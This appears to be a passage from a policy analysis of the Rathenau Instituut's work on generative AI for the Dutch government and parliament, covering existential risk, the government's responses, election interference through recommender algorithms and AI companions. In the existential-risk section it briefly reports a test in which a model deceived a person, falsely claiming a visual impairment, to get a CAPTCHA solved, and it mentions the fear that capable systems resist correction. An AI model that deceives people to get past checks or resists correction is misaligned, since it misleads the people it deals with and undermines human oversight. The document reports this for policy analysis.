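"New" here mostly means new to Dutch policy. The institute explained that these subjects had played little or no part in digital policy during the previous four years. Its own researchers had already discussed property and human contact in 2017. The list therefore describes gaps in the government's agenda better than it describes what generative AI had changed.

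### Human extinction and present harms

The scan's first paragraph describes a dispute among experts. Some think computers are becoming so powerful that they threaten humanity's survival, while others find this exaggerated or point to short-term risks such as prejudice and wrong answers.

The Rathenau Instituut explained the reasoning in a short box. Some experts see generative AI as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute described as systems that perform so many tasks so well that they become highly autonomous. Such systems might pursue goals on a large scale that their developers and users never intended. Critics consider this speculative and think it distracts from unreliable answers, disinformation, bias and lack of transparency. The box names no experts on either side. The institute added only that the models can already do far more than a single task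 and already affect society, whatever they turn out to be capable of.

The chapter on risks contains one piece of evidence, a test in which a model had to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out robots. The model got a person to solve it by claiming to have a visual impairment. The institute called such examples worrying and wrote that they explain why some people fear an existential risk in the long term. In its conclusion, it repeated that experts disagree, but did not choose a side or estimate a probability.

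This is fair to both camps, but it does little to help members of parliament judge between them. The institute did not examine why a capable system might resist correction, or what evidence would make the fear more or less plausible. None of its five policy options mentions loss of control. The closest is to take harmful applications off the market. That only works if somebody notices the harm in time and can still switch the system off, which people who fear extinction doubt.

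In the Tweede Kamer, the pro-European party Volt thought the government's vision paid too little attention to existential risk, and the centrist NSC asked about losing control of AI. State secretary van Huffelen replied on 27 June 2024 in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024). She cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, by her account, a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5%. The survey question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction.

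Van Huffelen acknowledged the long-term threat and rejected the idea that it competes with present harms for attention. She argued that research into safer and more transparent models, international agreements and monitoring of what models can do all help against both. She also read the AI Act as requiring the makers of the most powerful models to consider existential risks explicitly. When Volt asked her to add the subject to the vision, she answered that the necessary actions were already in it. Her position was clearer than the institute's, though it created no new policy.

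### The government's vision and its answers

The scan reached the Tweede Kamer together with the vision on 18 January 2024. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en de Ministers* (2024), the cabinet set out four principles: generative AI should be safe, be fair, serve human welfare and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The table compares the institute's five options with that letter and the answers of June 2024.

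| The institute's option | What the government took up | What it did not take up, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market | Relies on the AI Act, under which the EU's AI Office can withdraw a general-purpose model | No system of permits before release, which the institute had suggested; no reason given |
| Make legal frameworks future-proof | Continuous monitoring of whether law and policy suffice | No extra competition rules, because the market is young and rivalry strong |
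| Invest in international AI policy | Work through the EU, the Council of Europe, the UN and the AI safety summits | Little difference |
| Set an ambitious agenda for responsible generative AI | €13.5 million for GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model; plans for a public test facility | Little difference, but GPT-NL was already under way |
| Encourage public debate | Courses, library programmes and dialogues, including the institute's own | Little difference |

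The institute and the cabinet disagreed most about the second option. The institute wanted the government to begin by thoroughly evaluating Dutch and European policy. The cabinet cited the scan when it promised to monitor the law, but in the same letter it already judged existing policy largely suited to the challenges, which made a later evaluation less likely to change its view.

On copyright, the Rathenau Instituut had asked politicians to choose between a law that favours AI and one that protects creators, and had pointed out that creators often cannot discover whether a company has used their work. Van Huffelen answered that training probably falls under an existing exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy a work to which they have lawful access unless the owner has expressly reserved it. The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of the training material should help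 owners check this. But a reservation works only for the future, and van Huffelen conceded that a model cannot unlearn what it has already learned, so her answer did not resolve the institute's objection for work that companies had already used.

Volt's members quoted the scan but overstated it, writing that the institute had found current policy inadequate on discrimination, competition, working conditions, safety and disinformation. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, van Huffelen correctly pointed out that the institute had spoken only of a "real possibility" that policy would fall short. But the institute had concluded from that possibility that action was necessary, and her correction does not show that policy was adequate.

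The government was considering a "rapid response team" of AI experts that could also intervene. In the scan, the institute had asked what intervening would mean and how such a team would relate to the regulators. Volt asked almost the same thing, and van Huffelen answered that an advisory body has no power to intervene. The institute's work probably helped members get a clear answer, though they may have thought of the question themselves.

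The government also used the scan to settle outstanding promises and motions. According to the annex *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, the scan and the vision together fulfilled a promise to send parliament research on AI's effects on society and dealt, wholly or in part, with four motions. The scan suited a motion asking for an inventory of AI's harmful consequences much better than one by Volt's leader, Laurens Dassen, asking for an impact analysis of each ministry, because the institute had studied sectors such as education and healthcare, not ministries. When Volt asked whether the government considered Dassen's motion fully carried out, van Huffelen pointed to the scan, the vision and a request for advice from the Social and Economic Council.

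Her answer to D66 on the benefits of generative AI was also selective. She took a list of advantages for education from the scan, including saved time and better learning results, but left out the institute's doubts, which came directly after the list.

### Rules for civil servants

The government made rules for its own staff separately from the scan. In mid-2023 it questioned eight organisations, including the tax authority and the defence ministry, and found many officials already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT. On 11 December 2023 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties issued a provisional position. In principle, officials could not use tools that the government had no contract for if doing so risked breaking the law. For any other use, their organisation first had to assess the risks to personal data and human rights.

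The ministry gave legal reasons, after taking advice from the state's lawyer and the Data Protection Authority. A company might reuse what officials typed, and its training data might contain personal information or copyrighted work. Without a contract, the government could not negotiate about either risk. The institute had described the same problems, but the ministry based its draft on the European Commission's internal guidelines.

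A new state secretary, Zsolt Szabó, replaced these rules on 22 April 2025. The RKI-netwerk's *Kader voor waardevolle, verantwoorde en ethische inzet van generatieve AI* (2025), a framework by fourteen state research and planning institutes, sums up the new approach as "allowed, provided that". Organisations still had to follow the law and assess risks beforehand, and officials still could not normally use tools on consumer terms. But the government now put the opportunities first and preferred open-source systems and European partners. The institute had recommended a preference for open source in public purchasing, but the ministry had already adopted one in its 2023 rules, so the scan may not have caused this preference.

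### The message of March 2025

The institute returned to the subject before a debate of the Tweede Kamer's digital affairs committee on 18 March 2025. The Rathenau Instituut's message to parliament, *De opmars van manipulatie en hyperpersonalisatie* (2025) ("The rise of manipulation and hyperpersonalisation"), considered generative AI together with virtual and augmented reality. A headset can record a wearer's hand movements and pupil reflexes, from which software may infer feelings and preferences. A company could then adapt what the wearer sees to influence a purchase or a vote. This is the loop of measuring and steering that van Est and Gerritsen described in 2017, but with more intimate data.

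The message offered six options. For two of them, informing users and strengthening the GDPR, it named the ministers or regulator members could approach. The most specific proposal concerned the GDPR, which gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation uses them to identify someone. A company that records pupil reflexes to infer a person's mood can therefore avoid the stricter rules. The institute proposed dropping this condition and considering a ban on processing some data, such as pupil reflexes and brain data. It also suggested a "data codicil" in which people record how others may use their data after their death.

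The other options included allowing bans on augmented reality in some public places and giving regulators enough money and expertise. The Rathenau Instituut also repeated its first option from 2023, to ensure that harmful applications can be taken off the market. The AI Act had become law by then, but the institute expected it to miss some risky systems. The institute again mentioned permits and mandatory consultation with the regulator before release, and added yearly independent assessments.

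The institute's first recommendation was to strengthen knowledge of new technology in government and parliament, and it offered to help provide that knowledge. It has a legal task to do so, but it also has an interest in the recommendation. The 2024 exchange only partly supports the recommendation, because Volt and the ministry both had the scan, yet Volt overstated its conclusion and the ministry used it to answer a motion that it did not fit.

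## Elections, AI companions and AI in science, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, six months after its message on manipulation, the institute received a request from the Tweede Kamer. The chamber's digital affairs committee wanted to know how foreign states could interfere in elections through recommender algorithms, the software social media platforms use to choose and order what each user sees. In its letter, the committee cited the Romanian presidential election of 2024 as one reason. Romania's constitutional court had ordered a new vote, partly because of a campaign on TikTok. The Tweede Kamer approved the request on 30 September (*Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen*, 2025), a month before the Dutch parliamentary election.

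### How interference through an algorithm works

Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues (2026), in *Scrolling towards the ballot box*, the English edition of *Scrollend naar de stembus*, traced the problem to how platforms earn money. Since 2016 many large platforms have ranked posts by expected engagement, meaning the chance that a user will like, share, comment on or keep watching a post. Engagement keeps people on the platform, where they see more advertising. Anyone who fakes engagement can therefore mislead both the software and the people who see the post.

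Suppose a platform shows each new post to 1,000 users and then spreads the posts that get the most reactions. An ordinary post gets 30 reactions. If 50 of the 1,000 users are fake accounts that always react, the same post gets about 78, and the platform ranks it far above posts that real people liked just as much. Real platforms combine many other signals and remove some fake accounts, but they still depend on reactions that outsiders can buy or organise.

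Călin Georgescu, who had no campaign budget, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after his TikTok following grew by 2,500% in a month. Organisers on Telegram told thousands of Romanians to spread messages in his favour, and supporters put his hashtags under posts that were already popular, including a rival's. Paid influencers asked their followers to describe an ideal president while praising qualities that matched his. A Utrecht researcher found that only seven of forty such videos disclosed the payment. The Romanian security services blamed a foreign actor, and Georgescu denied being behind the campaign. It remains hard to say whether the campaign changed the result.

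Some content spreads well without such help. American researchers showed in 2025 that X's algorithm amplified angry, sad and fearful posts, and that users did not value the political posts it recommended. "Amplified" means shown more than under another way of ranking, and no ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours people who post constantly. Several studies also found that X recommends more right-wing content, but in one of them the difference disappeared once the researcher corrected for users' political preferences.

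### The October 2025 election

The Netherlands voted on 29 October 2025. The next month, the Rathenau Instituut (2025) told parliament that it did not yet have a full picture of what had happened. Civil society groups had found suspicious accounts, but only the platforms have the data to establish whether accounts work together. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates platforms, lets researchers request this data. The practical rules for these requests took effect on election day, as two members of the cabinet later acknowledged in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026).

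Journalists at RTL Nieuws made some progress without the data by investigating more than 550 fake accounts that posed as Dutch people on X. Operators in Nigeria managed at least 225 of them. Together, the accounts sent over 23,000 messages, mostly reposts of real Dutch users. They most often reposted the far-right politician Geert Wilders and the party Forum for Democracy, and reposted the CDA and the VVD once each. Other researchers found a network that had liked many posts by Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, and traced it to a Vietnamese company that sells likes.

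Ex and colleagues call the RTL case an interference campaign, but it does not clearly meet their definition, which requires a foreign state or someone acting for one. They name no state behind the accounts, and they note elsewhere that some people run such accounts to make money. The likes for Timmermans are even weaker evidence of state involvement, because anyone can order likes for any politician.

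The interior ministry's experience gives firmer evidence of how platforms respond. On 17 October it reported to X a post that told GroenLinks-PvdA voters to vote for two candidates, which would have invalidated their ballots. X left the post up. Meta was warned on 20 October and removed it on 25 October, four days before the vote.

### The full report and the cabinet's answer

The institute published the full report on 11 March 2026, a week before the municipal elections. It studied academic, legal and journalistic sources, questioned platforms in writing, and held a session with experts. It did not measure whether interference changes election results, compare the platforms, or examine chatbots, which a growing number of voters seem to use for voting advice.

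In a position paper that March, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) reported the experts' view that platforms do not seem to take even simple measures such as removing fake accounts. That is too strong as a general statement. According to the full report, TikTok removed 187,000 fake accounts before the Czech parliamentary election, though a pro-Russian network still reached between five and nine million views.

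The institute's main proposal was to change how platforms rank posts. A platform could favour posts that appeal to people who normally disagree, check posts before they go viral, or give new accounts less reach around an election. In one experiment on X, researchers moved divisive posts further down the feed, and users felt less hostile towards political opponents. The users also spent five minutes less on the platform, which explains why a company might not make the change voluntarily.

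The three coalition parties, D66, VVD and CDA, had gone further in their January 2026 agreement, promising a ban on "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms". In a June position paper, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) warned that a ban could conflict with freedom of expression and argued that intervening in the design would work better. The argument is convincing for measures that don't depend on what a post says, such as limiting the reach of hyperactive accounts. But the institute's options also include giving "anti-democratic" posts less weight, which still requires someone to decide which posts are anti-democratic.

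State secretary Aerdts and interior minister Heerma answered the report on 1 June 2026.

| The institute's proposal | The cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
| Ask platforms which changes to their algorithms they have considered and tested | Agrees |
| Rank posts to build bridges between groups | Commissions research into feasibility, desirability and legal basis, for use in the EU's 2027 review of the DSA |
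| Set up an independent body to detect interference | Is preparing a detection organisation and a law; a trial began with the municipal elections and continues until the organisation starts |
| Let users choose an algorithm from another provider | Is exploring this and wants to support experiments |
| Make decisions on election disputes more independent | Has set out the main lines of a new procedure; more news at the end of 2026 |
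| Consider a moratorium on AI systems in election campaigns | No answer |

The institute and the cabinet may still disagree about the detection body. The institute wanted it to be independent, with safeguards against political influence and censorship, because a government that can label a campaign as foreign interference could use that power against its opponents. The cabinet stressed that the government itself must be able to detect foreign campaigns. The bill, which the minister planned to open for consultation at the end of 2026, will have to specify who controls the body.

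In the letter, the cabinet also misleadingly wrote that three research reports, including the institute's, broadly found that the election had been free and fair. The institute had not investigated whether it was, and had concluded that nobody outside the platforms could determine independently enough whether interference had occurred. The cabinet had better grounds for its own judgement, which it based partly on the work of the parliamentary committee that examined the result.

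### Citizens on AI companions

The interior ministry asked the institute to find out what citizens want from future digital technology. The first part of this programme covered AI companions, which are chatbots offered as a friend, partner or therapist, or as a simulation of someone who has died. The results are in the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (2026) ("How many pixels is a hug?").

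The institute held two one-day citizen panels of 48 people each, in Groningen in November 2024 and in Rotterdam in February 2025. It also held fourteen shorter sessions in places such as schools, a library and a church, and with people who have a mild intellectual disability. Participants first discussed what they valued in their relationships. They then saw examples of existing and imaginary technology, reconsidered their values, and discussed what should happen and who should act.

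Participants were fairly open to technology that helps people deal with one another. One woman already asked ChatGPT for advice when her relationship was difficult, because few people around her could talk about such things. Many saw a place for a digital therapist if its use was temporary and a professional supervised it. They disagreed about Paro, the robotic seal that van Est and Gerritsen had discussed in 2017. A churchgoer rejected it because it deceives people with dementia, while another participant compared it to giving a child a toy to keep your hands free.

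Participants objected much more to companions meant to replace human contact. They said that a chatbot cannot really care, never contradicts its user, and serves a company's interests. "Is it your partner, or is it a product?" one asked. They feared that people who get used to a friend without needs or bad moods would lose the skills that human friendship requires. They also worried that conversations with chatbots that imitate the dead would mix with real memories, and that companies would profit from grief. Many wanted to decide during their lifetime what happens to their data, which the institute calls a right to digital mortality. This idea resembles the "data codicil" the institute had proposed in March 2025.

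The institute found that Dutch and European policy mainly protects the individual user. On that approach, people may choose a companion as long as it handles their data carefully, does not mislead them and gives reliable advice. Nothing in it limits the sale of intimacy as such, or considers what happens to a society in which many people turn to machines for it. The institute therefore proposed three lines of policy:

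- sharpen existing law, strengthen supervision and encourage responsible design;
- develop rules that limit the commercialisation of intimate relationships;
- help people use the technology responsibly, and address the loneliness that makes it attractive.

The second line is the most far-reaching. The institute based it on a collective idea of human dignity from biomedical law, which stops people from treating human material as a source of profit even where individual freedom would favour allowing it. Van Est and Gerritsen had used the same field of law as their model in 2017, when they proposed a right to meaningful human contact. The comparison has a weakness, because a ban on selling organs protects people whom poverty might drive to sell, while the user of a companion is the buyer. It works better for the dead, whose voice and face a company could sell without their consent. For living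 adults, evidence of harm or manipulation would be a stronger ground for restrictions than dignity alone. Some participants wanted others to be free to use such technology if it helped them.

The dialogues cannot show how many Dutch people hold any of these views. The institute acknowledged that it reported the variety of opinions instead of counting them. The number of participants is also unclear. The institute gives about 130 people for the local sessions, or about 230 with the panels, but the figures on its own map add up to at least 194 for the local sessions, including 133 school pupils. The examples may also have influenced the answers, since participants reacted to promotional films, provocative statements and technology that does not exist.

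Dialogues are better at showing people's reasons and how those reasons hold up in discussion. Participants often welcomed AI companions for lonely people at first, but after talking longer they decided that chatbots would treat only the symptoms of loneliness and might make it worse. That prediction may be right, but it is about other people, since most participants could not imagine befriending a chatbot themselves any time soon. Only research on actual users can test it, and participants asked for this.

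*Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Van Trigt, 2026) reported the programme's interim results on 4 September. Project leader Willemine Willems spoke of "much discomfort and resistance" towards the latest digital developments. This is consistent with the first report, but it describes only the people who took part. The programme continues until 2027, with dialogues on democracy and the living environment.

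### Advice to the Jetten cabinet

The institute also raised AI companions with Rob Jetten's new cabinet. In early 2026, apparently on its own initiative, it commented on six ambitions in the coalition agreement. Its *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands") calls for extra legal protection and stricter conditions of use for chatbots that simulate human relationships.

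The coalition wanted organisations to adopt AI faster. It made AI and digitalisation one of four priorities of its industrial policy and promised to remove obstacles to AI infrastructure, such as slow permits and a lack of space and energy. It also expected AI to contribute to smarter healthcare. The institute supported innovation but warned against "innovation simplism", the assumption that new technology will solve social problems by itself. A digital tool can hide a teacher shortage without ending it, and generative AI has created new problems in education. The institute also advised the cabinet to temper inflated expectations of emerging technology.

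That last piece of advice has held up less well for AI than the rest. AI agents have progressed rapidly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which supports the coalition's view that waiting has drawbacks. This progress does not show that a hospital or school will benefit, which depends on how the organisation uses the technology and what happens to the time it saves.

Faster adoption also makes it harder to achieve the coalition's aim of reducing the country's digital dependence, which the coalition agreement called too great. The institute explained the danger with recent cases. The International Criminal Court had moved to another supplier after the United States threatened to cut off its access to Microsoft. An American company planned to take over Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, which could give the American government access to Dutch data. Yet the tax authority, customs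 and the benefits agency had just decided to move to Microsoft 365. The research organisation TNO reported a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models.

The institute saw two causes. First, the government had not decided what it wanted, for example whether to support European companies, bring some infrastructure into public hands, or continue with the American firms on stricter terms. Second, its ambitions had little effect on what agencies bought. The institute recommended clear targets, a map of critical infrastructure and its vulnerabilities, an overview of alternatives, and changes to the government's own purchasing. These steps are practical, but an agency with no suitable alternative will also need money and time.

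The Rathenau Instituut warned that simplifying European rules through the Digital Omnibus must not harm citizens' rights or the interests of businesses. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had expressed similar concerns. The Omnibus simplifies and delays parts of the EU's digital laws, so the Rathenau Instituut overstated its effect by describing it as a replacement for laws such as the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA. Delay can also affect rights. Until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, for instance, the act does not oblige a public body to assess how such a system affects people before using it.

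None of the institute's recommendations under the six ambitions mentions autonomous AI agents or the loss of control over advanced AI. On new technology, the institute advised the cabinet to monitor concrete applications and the concerns they raise, work with other countries, and tighten the law where necessary, with brain data as its example. Participants in the dialogues talked about losing control in the sense that digitalisation would continue whether they wanted it or not. The election study treats automated accounts as tools that people use to deceive voters.

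### AI in science

On 31 March 2026, the Rathenau Instituut brought together about 25 experts who develop or use generative AI in and around research to discuss which policies could lead to desirable use. In its report on the meeting, *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026), the institute wrote that AI can speed up, deepen and enrich research, but that it also carries great risks and challenges common ideas about how science works and what scientific knowledge is.

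The institute then spoke with ten mathematicians and physicists for *AI in de wetenschap 5*, an article published on 8 October 2026. The institute observed that AI seemed to be radically changing even the theoretical sciences, and argued that this exposes vulnerabilities in the science system. The choice of disciplines was timely, as OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that same month. In 2023, the institute had raised the concern that universities can hardly check companies' claims. Proofs that a computer can verify partly address this concern, but universities still depend on companies for the models that find such proofs.
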